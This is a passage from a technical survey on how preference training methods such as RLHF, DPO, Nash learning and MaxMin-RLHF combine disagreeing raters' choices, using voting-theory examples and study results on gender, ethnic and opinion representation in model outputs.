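Some of the lost variety is wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a programming test. Opinions and fictional characters have no correct answer to filter by, so it is harder to tell how much of their narrowing is an improvement.

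A loss of overall variety also does not show which group becomes more common. Gadhia and colleagues found a rise in female characters in OLMo 3's stories. This is compatible with a loss of variety, because stories can become more alike while the typical character changes from a man to a woman.

### Video models after preference tuning

The clearest evidence that preference training can itself change group shares comes from video. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned the same video model separately with each of several reward models. Each prompt described a person from one of seven ethnic groups doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, without naming a gender. They generated ten videos per prompt, and three vision-language models labelled the main character.

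The table converts their gender scores into shares of men. It also gives each reward model's leaning, which is its average score for pictures of men minus its average score for pictures of women, measured in standard deviations. A positive leaning means the model scores pictures of men higher on average.

| Reward model | Leaning | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
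| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

Every reward model shifted the share of men towards the gender it preferred, but stronger preferences did not reliably produce larger shifts. HPSv2.1 preferred women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward model built to favour women did. This may be because stronger preferences for particular activities were averaged out, or because the reward models favoured other features that tend to appear with women in videos.

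Cai and colleagues did not train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the existing skew. The formula predicts that equal rewards would instead leave the skew unchanged, but this is only a rough guide because their tuning method differs from standard RLHF. Training a neutral reward model would have tested the single-output argument directly.

The leanings may come from the raters, but the evidence is mixed. In the data behind HPSv2.0, raters who chose between a picture of a man and one of a woman favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In the data behind PickScore, raters favoured women for 11 of 18, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

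Tuning with HPSv2.1 seems to have worsened the ethnic balance, although Cai and colleagues say it improved the balance for white and Black people. They base this on the score for white overrepresentation, which fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Their formula subtracts one seventh from each group's share, but the published scores fit a calculation that subtracts one divided by the number of groups that appeared. On that reading, when no ethnicity was specified, white people made up 89% of the characters before tuning and 93% after it, and the score fell only because the number of groups that appeared dropped from four to two. Black people appeared in 5 of 420 videos before tuning and in none afterwards.

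## How preference training settles disagreement between groups

Preference training turns the choices of many raters into one model, much as an election turns many votes into one result. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) formalizes this comparison by treating each training method as a voting rule that takes the raters' rankings and the starting model's probabilities and returns new probabilities for the outputs. The choice of method therefore determines what happens when groups of raters disagree.

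### One reward for raters who disagree

Standard RLHF fits one set of Bradley–Terry rewards to all raters' choices. This works well if raters share tastes and differ only through random error. If they hold conflicting views, one set of rewards usually can't reproduce all the comparison results.

Suppose raters compare three answers about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Sixty percent rank a broad expansion first, an expansion with exemptions second and no change last. The other 40 percent rank the expansion with exemptions first, no change second and the broad expansion last.

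| Answer | Preferred to broad expansion | Preferred to exemptions | Preferred to no change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Exemptions | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No change | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The last column ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Exemptions win, although 60% of the raters prefer the broad expansion to both alternatives.

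A fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers in the same order as counting their wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the case where every answer faces the same mix of opponents and the reward model can give each answer any score. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also won more often overall.

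In the car-free example, the fitted rewards imply that 58% of raters prefer exemptions to a broad expansion, but only 40% do. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, training with a KL penalty strength of 0.1 makes it recommend exemptions about 95% of the time.

Borda favours answers that few people strongly oppose. This can protect a minority from an answer it dislikes, as it does here. But it also works against a group when most other raters rank its favourite answer low. Critics also object that it rewards bland answers.

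Small decisions about the data can change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, not the size of the majority. Training then ranks answers by the number of pairwise contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The broad expansion wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

The number of similar answers also matters. If raters saw four wordings of the broad expansion and one of each alternative, each of the four would win 54% of its comparisons and exemptions would win 52%. Developers usually use a model to generate the answers that raters compare, so a view that appears often in the model's output may gain an advantage before anyone votes. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but a developer must first decide which answers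 count as similar.

Holliday and colleagues showed that, unlike Borda, DPO can harm an answer when a new rater ranks it first. They used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four answers and about 17 raters on average. In one case, with Mistral Nemo as the starting model, adding a rater who ranked an answer first cut its probability from 87% to 27%. This can happen because the new ranking also changes the rewards of the other answers, and it can help a rival more than the answer ranked first.

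Most of the rankings were not sensitive to a single rater. Among those that were, 14–20% allowed a reversal of this kind or its opposite, in which a rater who ranks an answer last makes it more likely. These figures are for a penalty strength of 0.1. The reversals were negligible when the starting model gave all four answers equally often.

### A 51/49 split and Nash learning

With only two answers, Borda and majority voting pick the same winner, and the difficulty is that a model can end up never giving the other answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of raters of almost equal size. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. The reward for A is then higher by log(51/49), about 0.04. Without a KL penalty, a model earns the highest average reward by always answering A. If two in every hundred raters switch from A to B, it does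 so by always answering B.

In practice, the KL penalty makes this result less extreme, but the result then also depends on the starting model. If the starting model is evenly split, a penalty strength of 0.1 gives a 60/40 split and a strength of 0.01 gives 98/2.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses a model that predicts, for any two outputs, the share of raters who would prefer one to the other, instead of giving each output a single reward. In training, two language models each give an answer, and each model's score is the share of raters who would prefer its answer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can beat the model more than half the time on average.

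For the 51/49 split, suppose one model answers A with probability p and its opponent does so with probability q. The first model's chance of winning is

0.5 + 0.01 × (p − q)

Each model does best by answering A as often as possible, so both always answer A. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning therefore gives the same result as RLHF. With a penalty strength of 0.008, which the method's inventors used in their reported experiments, a model that starts evenly split ends up at 78/22 in favor of A.

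In the car-free example, Nash learning would choose the broad expansion, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. It mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, which can happen even if each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B (65%), B to C (75%), and C to A (60%).

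Without a penalty, Nash learning would give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The mixture depends on the margins between answers, not the sizes of the groups, so the 35% whose favourite is B get their favourite less often than the 25% whose favourite is C.

Nash learning also has faults that DPO lacks. Holliday and colleagues prove that, when the penalty is weak, an answer's probability can fall because a rater moves it up in a ranking. If every rater ranks all the answers without ties, this can happen at any penalty strength below 0.125. In one CoVal example, moving an answer up lowered its probability from 59% to 45%.

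The result can also depend on which group's rankings a developer trains on first. At a strength of 0.01, Holliday and colleagues found that in about a fifth of the CoVal cases, the raters could be split so that reversing the order changed the result by at least one percentage point. In one example, each order made a different answer nearly certain. In theory, DPO gives the same result in either order.

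### Distortion and strength of preference

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how much the choice matters to that person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much satisfaction this can cost. They give each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. The distortion of a training method is

highest achievable average utility / average utility under the method

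in the worst case, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users may get only a quarter of the satisfaction they could have had.

Each rater chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a rater chooses A over B depends on the difference between their utilities for A and B, multiplied by a number s that measures how consistently raters choose what they prefer. At s = 5, a rater with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B chooses A 99.3% of the time. The table gives the bounds for large s.

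| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s, or without any bound |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee. By the exact formulas, it is guaranteed at least 39% of the highest achievable average utility at s = 5, compared with 16% for RLHF without a KL limit.

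No method can do better because very different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose that at s = 5, 20% of raters have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for B, while the other 80% have a utility of 0.1 for B and 0 for A. The minority almost always chooses A, but members of the majority choose B only 62% of the time, so A and B each win half of the comparisons. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. If there were many answers like B and only one like A, every comparison would split evenly, and a training method could find A only by chance.

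The exponential result for RLHF relies on an unusual situation in which raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, that the starting model almost never gives. If a tiny minority loves B, B can beat C slightly more often than A does and earn a higher reward, even though A gives far more satisfaction on average. The KL limit keeps the trained model from moving to C, so it chooses B. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can be this large when the compared answers come from the starting model. The unbounded result holds only when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

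Low distortion does not guarantee that each group is satisfied, because the measure averages over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes this point about Nash learning and looks for a guarantee that holds for several groups at once. It allows a system to give different users different mixes of answers.

Collecting more information from each rater would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater reveal enough about the population to optimize other goals, such as one that favours broad approval over benefits to one group. Developers could also record how long raters take to decide. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which response times carry enough information about strength of preference to bring distortion down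 to 1 as the data grow.

### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

If combining all raters into one reward causes the problem, a natural fix is to fit several. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters, who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred short answers, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical ones. The researchers sorted the raters into three clusters based on their choices and compared one reward model for everyone with a separate model for each cluster.

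| | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best-served group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-served group | 40.3% | 63.5% |

The single model did worse for these raters than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Gopinadh and colleagues call the group it served best the majority, but all three groups were the same size. The experiment therefore shows that averaging opposed tastes can make a reward model predict poorly for some raters, but not that larger groups dominate smaller ones. The reward models were also very simple, and the team did not use them to train a language model.

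Separate rewards still leave open what a single model should do when the rewards disagree. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MaxMin-RLHF*, answers this by serving the worst-off group. It trains the model to maximize

lowest average reward of any group − β × KL divergence from the starting model

At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the generative model to raise that reward. The method needs a reward model for each group but not necessarily demographic labels. If the groups are unknown, the program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the reward models and repeats. This requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person and a specified number of groups.

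Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a model trained on one reward falls short of a model made for a particular group. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but its scope is narrow. No single model, including a MaxMin model, can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things.

The first test used GPT-2, and 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews while 20% favoured short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

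In a harder test using the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. For one pair, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices correctly 67% and 70% of the time when both groups had the same number of raters. When one group had ten times as many raters, the reward model was right 72% of the time for the majority and 42% for the minority. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging for each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

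| Groups | MaxMin | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize the large advantage over the 10-to-1 models, but the middle column is the fairer comparison because they describe the raters in their MaxMin training as evenly divided. In that comparison, the result for the worse-served group improved by only 1 to 6 points, on a test of 50 prompts.

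Serving the worst-off group also differs from proportional representation. Suppose two groups prefer different answers, and each has a utility of 1 for its favourite and 0 for the other. Without a KL penalty, MaxMin gives each answer half the time, whether the groups are 51% and 49% of raters or 99% and 1%. People who think every group deserves the same service may welcome equal shares for opinions, but they give a tiny group with extreme views as much influence as everyone else.

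It is also hard to say which group is worst off. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry reward changes none of the predictions, so the rewards have no natural zero. A developer has to choose a common scale for the groups' rewards, and that choice can determine which group the training favours.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues aim for proportionality, meaning that an answer's share of the outputs should match the share of raters who rank it first. They want a method to meet four conditions, or axioms:

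- **Monotonicity:** moving an answer up in some rankings never makes it less likely.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers A to B, A is at least as likely as B.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each answer's share of the outputs is at least α times the share of raters who rank it first, where α is above 0 and equals 1 for perfect proportionality.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a limit that depends on a group's size applies to the share of outputs it can gain by misreporting its preferences.

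One voting rule, which voting theorists call random dictatorship, meets all four perfectly. It picks a rater at random, with equal chances for everyone, and gives that person's favourite answer. If raters split 51/49 between two answers, the model would give the first 51% of the time and the second 49%.

No method can carry out this rule using only the overall results of pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every comparison splits 50/50 in both populations, but the favourites are A and C in the first and B and C in the second, so the rule requires different outputs.

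The comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each alternative, so this group can't be larger than A's lowest share of support in any comparison. Kim and colleagues call this upper limit u and make each answer's probability proportional to it:

probability of answer i = uᵢ / (sum of u over all answers)

With two answers, the result is exactly proportional. In the car-free example, the limits are 0.6 for the broad expansion, 0.4 for exemptions and 0 for no change, so the outputs again match the raters' first choices. In the two populations above, all three limits are 0.5, so each answer appears a third of the time, including the one that is nobody's first choice. Each group of raters then gets two thirds of its fair share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise results can guarantee an α above 2/M for every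 population. With ten answers, no such method can guarantee groups more than a fifth of their fair share.

Another of their examples shows how the proportional method limits manipulation. Thirty percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Under Borda without a KL penalty, the model always outputs A. If the 45% pretend to like A least, it always outputs B. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises B's share of the outputs only from 36% to 45%. In general, a group with a fraction w of the raters can't push its favourite above (1 + w)/2 of the outputs.

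The method gives up some popularity for proportionality. The Condorcet winner is the answer that a majority prefers to every alternative, and Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose it and still guarantee other groups a share. They therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the method from proportionality towards majority rule. The table shows their results at the most proportional setting. Win rate is the average share of raters who prefer the method's output to a baseline, which is a random film in the first test and the original model's answer in the others.

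| Test | Standard method: win rate, α | Proportional method: win rate, α |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 20 films | RLHF: 78%, 0 | 60%, 0.49 |
| Favourite colour | DPO: 86%, 0.00 | 62%, 0.09 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | DPO: 77%, 0.13 | 76%, 0.14 |
| Answers in different styles | DPO: 85%, 0.38 | 84%, 0.50 |

The film test used real rankings from 1,297 people. Nash learning had a win rate of 77% and an α of 0, so it was no more proportional than RLHF. The other tests trained the small Qwen2.5-3B model on simulated preferences. For colours, the least well represented group still got only 9% of its fair share. The differences on expertise are too small to count as evidence for either method. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers by group in the last two tests, which adds error.

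This kind of proportionality protects people who share a favourite answer, but those people may not belong to the same social group. If older raters divide evenly among ten answers, nothing ensures that the model reflects older people's views as a whole. The method also ignores everything below a rater's first choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless variations on each view. A developer has to sort these variations into distinct answers before calculating each answer's share.

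### What Arrow's theorem proves

Arrow's theorem, from the middle of the 20th century, is the best-known result about the limits of voting. It concerns rules that combine voters' rankings into one overall ranking. If there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
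- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, not on their views of C.
- The overall ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Borda fails the second condition, as the car-free example shows. When raters also judge "no change", exemptions get a higher reward than the broad expansion. If the developer leaves out "no change", the broad expansion wins 60 to 40, though no rater has changed their mind.

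Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to RLHF, and concluded that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people decide matters private to them. Mishra recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

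Neither theorem supports so strong a conclusion. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for ranking three or more answers has at least one of the listed defects, but some defects matter much less than others. Many people would accept a rule whose ranking of two answers sometimes depends on a third, but few would accept a dictator. The theorem also does not cover rules that account for how strongly people care, or rules that return probabilities instead of a ranking. One rule of the latter kind, random dictatorship, treats all raters equally and never gives an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer. Sen's result assumes one outcome for everybody, but a chatbot can give different users different answers.

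Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, acknowledges that the formal conditions of Arrow's theorem do not transfer directly to RLHF. She uses the theorem to support a weaker claim, that every way of combining conflicting preferences involves a value judgment. That claim is sound, as the different winners in the car-free example illustrate. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

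Real reward models can rank B above A even if every rater prefers A. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the weights that fit best overall can get a unanimous comparison wrong. This failure comes from the limited form of the reward model rather than from Arrow's theorem, and Bradley–Terry rewards without that limit avoid it.

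### Questions with right answers

Proportionality is a poor goal for factual questions. If 20% of raters believe the Sun orbits the Earth, a model should not say so in a fifth of its replies. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods treat disagreement as noise around a shared truth and have worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree. Favouring the majority helps on such tasks. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, while a model that copies the raters' proportions is right 60% of the time.

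But by the same calculation, if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters can also share a mistake, for example when a false answer sounds confident. For questions with checkable answers, developers should therefore rely on evidence rather than any kind of vote.

The objection is much weaker for tastes, values and most pictures of people. Portraits of a female doctor and a male doctor can both be correct answers to the same prompt, so there is no single correct answer for the majority to find. Many disagreements involve both facts and values. How much traffic a car-free street would remove is a factual question, but whether the benefit justifies the inconvenience to drivers is a value judgment. A model could give the same traffic estimate in every reply and vary only the recommendation.

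People who believe that moral questions also have right answers can object to proportionality on those questions, because a proportional model gives hateful answers as often as raters prefer them. A developer can remove such answers before counting preferences. Removal is easy to justify for open hatred but much harder for unpopular views that many reasonable people hold.

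## Correcting the raters and the reward model

If raters do not resemble the public, even a method that reflects their preferences in exact proportion will misrepresent the public. Developers can change the mix of raters, or change the reward model so that it predicts every group's choices about equally well.

### Who rates

Early groups of raters were small and unusual. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiles the published details of several. Twenty-eight people, all under 55 and living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback for an early Anthropic assistant. Of the contractors on OpenAI's InstructGPT who answered a survey, 44% lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh.

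Kirk and colleagues' public dataset, PRISM, is much broader. It links the ratings of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to their demographic details. Most of them talked with several language models, often about values or controversial topics, and scored the replies. But 65% of the participants are white, 59% have a university degree and only 7% are 65 or older. About 48% live in the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because the researchers wanted a representative sample from each. Among the 530 participants who returned for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026), the share living in those two countries was 47%.

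Matching even one country's population was difficult. The American sample had too many white and middle-aged people, too few Hispanic people, and no Asian women aged 45–54. Kirk and colleagues cut it from 297 eligible people to 230 to bring it closer to the census, but some groups' shares still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points.

One study tested how much the choice of raters matters by repeatedly drawing panels of 100 Americans at random, taking the language model each panel rated highest, and checking how well it suited everyone else. All-male panels picked worse models for the whole sample than representative panels did. All-white panels picked better models for the whole sample but worse ones for people who are not white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed that loss.

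### Democratic Preference Optimization

Organizers of citizens' assemblies face the same problem, because volunteers are rarely a cross-section of the public. They set demographic quotas and hold a lottery among the possible panels that meet the quotas, a procedure known as sortition. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, February 2026) applies sortition to raters in a method called Democratic Preference Optimization. Its lottery maximizes the lowest individual chance of selection, then the second lowest, and so on.

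The method has two versions. Hard Panel draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. Soft Panel trains on everyone's comparisons but weights each rater by the chance of being drawn:

training loss = (sum over raters of πᵢ × Lᵢ) / k

Here πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection, k is the size of the panel, and Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits that rater's choices. Lᵢ is an average over the rater's comparisons, so raters who compare more pairs do not get more weight. Sana and colleagues prove that this loss equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw.

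Suppose 80 of 100 raters are under 50 and 20 are older, but the target population is split evenly between the two groups. A panel of 20 needs ten people from each group, so a younger rater has a 10/80 = 0.125 chance of being selected and an older one has a 10/20 = 0.5 chance. Under Soft Panel, each older rater counts four times as much as a younger one. If 70% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones prefer answer A, A's support is 62% unweighted and 50% weighted. A single Hard Panel would typically differ from that 50% by about 9 points. The weighted results from all 100 raters are only about as precise as those from 64 equally weighted raters.

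The quotas cover one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of Black people but no Black women. Multi-Group Proportional Representation exposes the same gap in model outputs.

Sana and colleagues applied the method to PRISM, with American adults as the target. They set quotas for seven attributes, including religion, education and age. More than half of PRISM's participants are non-religious or agnostic, compared with about three in ten American adults in the Pew survey used to set the religious quotas. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Only 56 of them came from PRISM's American study, so although the panel had roughly American proportions, most of its members were foreign.

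They then trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO and tested them against a "constitution" of 75 principles for AI behaviour. About 1,000 Americans, recruited to be broadly representative, had proposed and voted on these principles in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the answers from five versions of each model. The last three columns show how many of the other four versions each version beat on average.

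| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's rebalanced US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons at 8B, Hard Panel beat unweighted training 61.8% of the time, while Soft Panel beat it only 52.0% of the time. This difference is puzzling if representativeness explains the gains, since both versions aim for the same demographic mix. Repetition could also explain the gains. All the models received the same number of training updates, so the Hard Panel model trained on each comparison about 20 times and the unweighted model only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel and US-sample models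 for fewer steps, until their weights had changed about as much as the others', and the ranking held. But the Hard Panel model still trained on each comparison about 12 times. Training on 145 raters drawn without quotas would separate the two explanations.

The small advantage of Soft Panel is also hard to attribute to demographics, because unweighted training gives more influence to people who rated more pairs. The tests, which did not measure group shares, therefore provide some evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's values, but only weak evidence that quotas are the reason.

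### Rater groups and technical choices

Demographic quotas matter only if groups rate differently. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than average scores. Agreement within each group was also low, so a rater's group predicts fairly little about their judgment.

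The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. Training on women's ratings made replies 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. GPT-4o mini did the scoring, however, so the result does not show that Black participants would have found the lower-scoring replies less emotionally aware.

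The way the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than the gender of the raters.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average rating for each reply | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | 15.8 points |
| One rater's rating for each reply | 14.6 points |
| Only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. It also provided about three times as many training examples, but that cannot be the main reason, because averaging the ratings into one per reply worked nearly as well. Majority voting discards information about how strongly the minority disagreed. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less informative, because raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, leaving little data. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 for a choice between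 agreeing and disagreeing.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, are more sceptical, because people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out such raters reduces this noise, but it may undo the demographic balance if inconsistent answers are more common in some groups.

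### Whose choices the reward model mispredicts

A balanced set of raters can still produce a reward model that predicts some people's preferences much better than others'. Suppose one reward model correctly predicts the preferences of nine raters 70% of the time and those of a tenth rater 20% of the time, while another is correct 60% of the time for all ten. Standard training favours the first because its average accuracy is higher, at 65%.

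*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AIES conference on AI ethics, applies measures of income inequality to show how unequal prediction accuracy is across users. The maximal gap is the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted users. The Gini coefficient summarizes the differences between all pairs of users, with 0 meaning perfect equality. The Kuznets ratio divides the accuracy for the best-predicted fifth of users by that for the worst-predicted fifth. The Atkinson index can give extra weight to the worst-predicted users.

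They tested PickScore, one of the image reward models that Cai and colleagues used to tune a video model. Among users with more than 20 test comparisons, its average accuracy was 65.4%, but the gap between the best- and worst-predicted users was 92 percentage points. It was 2.4 times as accurate for the best-predicted fifth of users as for the worst-predicted fifth. The Gini coefficient was only 0.08, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have seen little inequality.

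Small samples exaggerate the maximal gap. If PickScore's true accuracy for a user is 65%, its measured accuracy over 20 comparisons could easily fall anywhere from 44% to 86%. But the published figures imply an accuracy of about 3% for the worst-predicted user, which is far too low to be due to chance.

These differences are between individuals and do not show whether the users whose preferences are predicted badly belong to the same demographic group. Gowaikar and colleagues could not run the same test on several well-known preference datasets because those datasets do not record which rater made each choice. Training a separate reward model for each group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, requires enough data from every group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority group poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the data.

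### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

Another approach keeps a single reward model but limits how unequal its errors can be. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a constraint to its training. For each comparison, the reward model gives a probability that the rater would choose the output that the rater did choose. Let qᵢ be the average of this probability for group i. The constraint is

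|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ γ for every pair of groups i and j

If the average is 0.70 for women and 0.60 for men, the gap of 0.10 exceeds a tolerance of 0.02. Training then adds a penalty that grows while the violation lasts. Raising the men's average to 0.68 would satisfy the constraint, but so would lowering the women's to 0.62, which is another case of levelling down. The ordinary training loss discourages levelling down but does not rule it out.

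This version is called demographic parity. A second version, equalized odds, applies the limit separately to comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly and to those it ranks incorrectly. A third, counterfactual fairness, compares groups only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. The text of its ambiguous questions does not contain the answer, so the right response is to say so. The table gives bias scores on those questions; lower is better.

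| Language model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy mostly changed little. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM ratings themselves. The constrained reward model also chose directly among the listed answers, so these scores do not show how a language model trained with it would behave.

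A theorem in the paper covers that further step. If two language models start from the same point and train with the same KL penalty, the one trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as the one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. This does not guarantee a fair model, because the ordinary one may be very unfair. The constraint also concerns how well the reward model predicts raters' preferences, not who appears in the outputs. If 80% of every group prefer pictures of male doctors, a reward model can predict all the groups equally well and still favour men.

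### Why a fair panel does not guarantee fair outputs

A representative panel may still prefer stereotyped outputs. Suppose a generator draws male and female doctors equally often, and 55% of the men and 55% of the women on the panel prefer the picture of a man. With a penalty strength of 0.1, preference training raises the share of men from 50% to about 88%. Gender quotas on the panel cannot prevent this, because men and women have the same preference. If the panel has no preference, training leaves any existing skew in place, by the single-output argument.

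When groups disagree, the majority on the panel can still prevail. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the panel and all its members prefer answer B, while 60% of the other members prefer answer A. Overall support for A is then 54%. If the model initially gives A and B equally often, training with the same penalty strength makes it give A about 83% of the time. Without the minority on the panel, it would give A about 98% of the time. Including the minority therefore helps, but B still appears only about 17% of the time despite having 46% support. A developer would have to change the voting rule to correct this.

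The panel may also leave out people whom the model depicts. PRISM includes 19 people born in Nigeria but nobody living there, partly because all the eligible African workers on its recruitment platform lived in South Africa. Its ratings therefore contain no local view of how to portray a nurse in Lagos. Quotas for American adults would not add people living in Nigeria, and no panel of adults includes children. Even when a very small group is included, it has few raters, since a group that makes up 1% of the population would get one or two of 145 seats.

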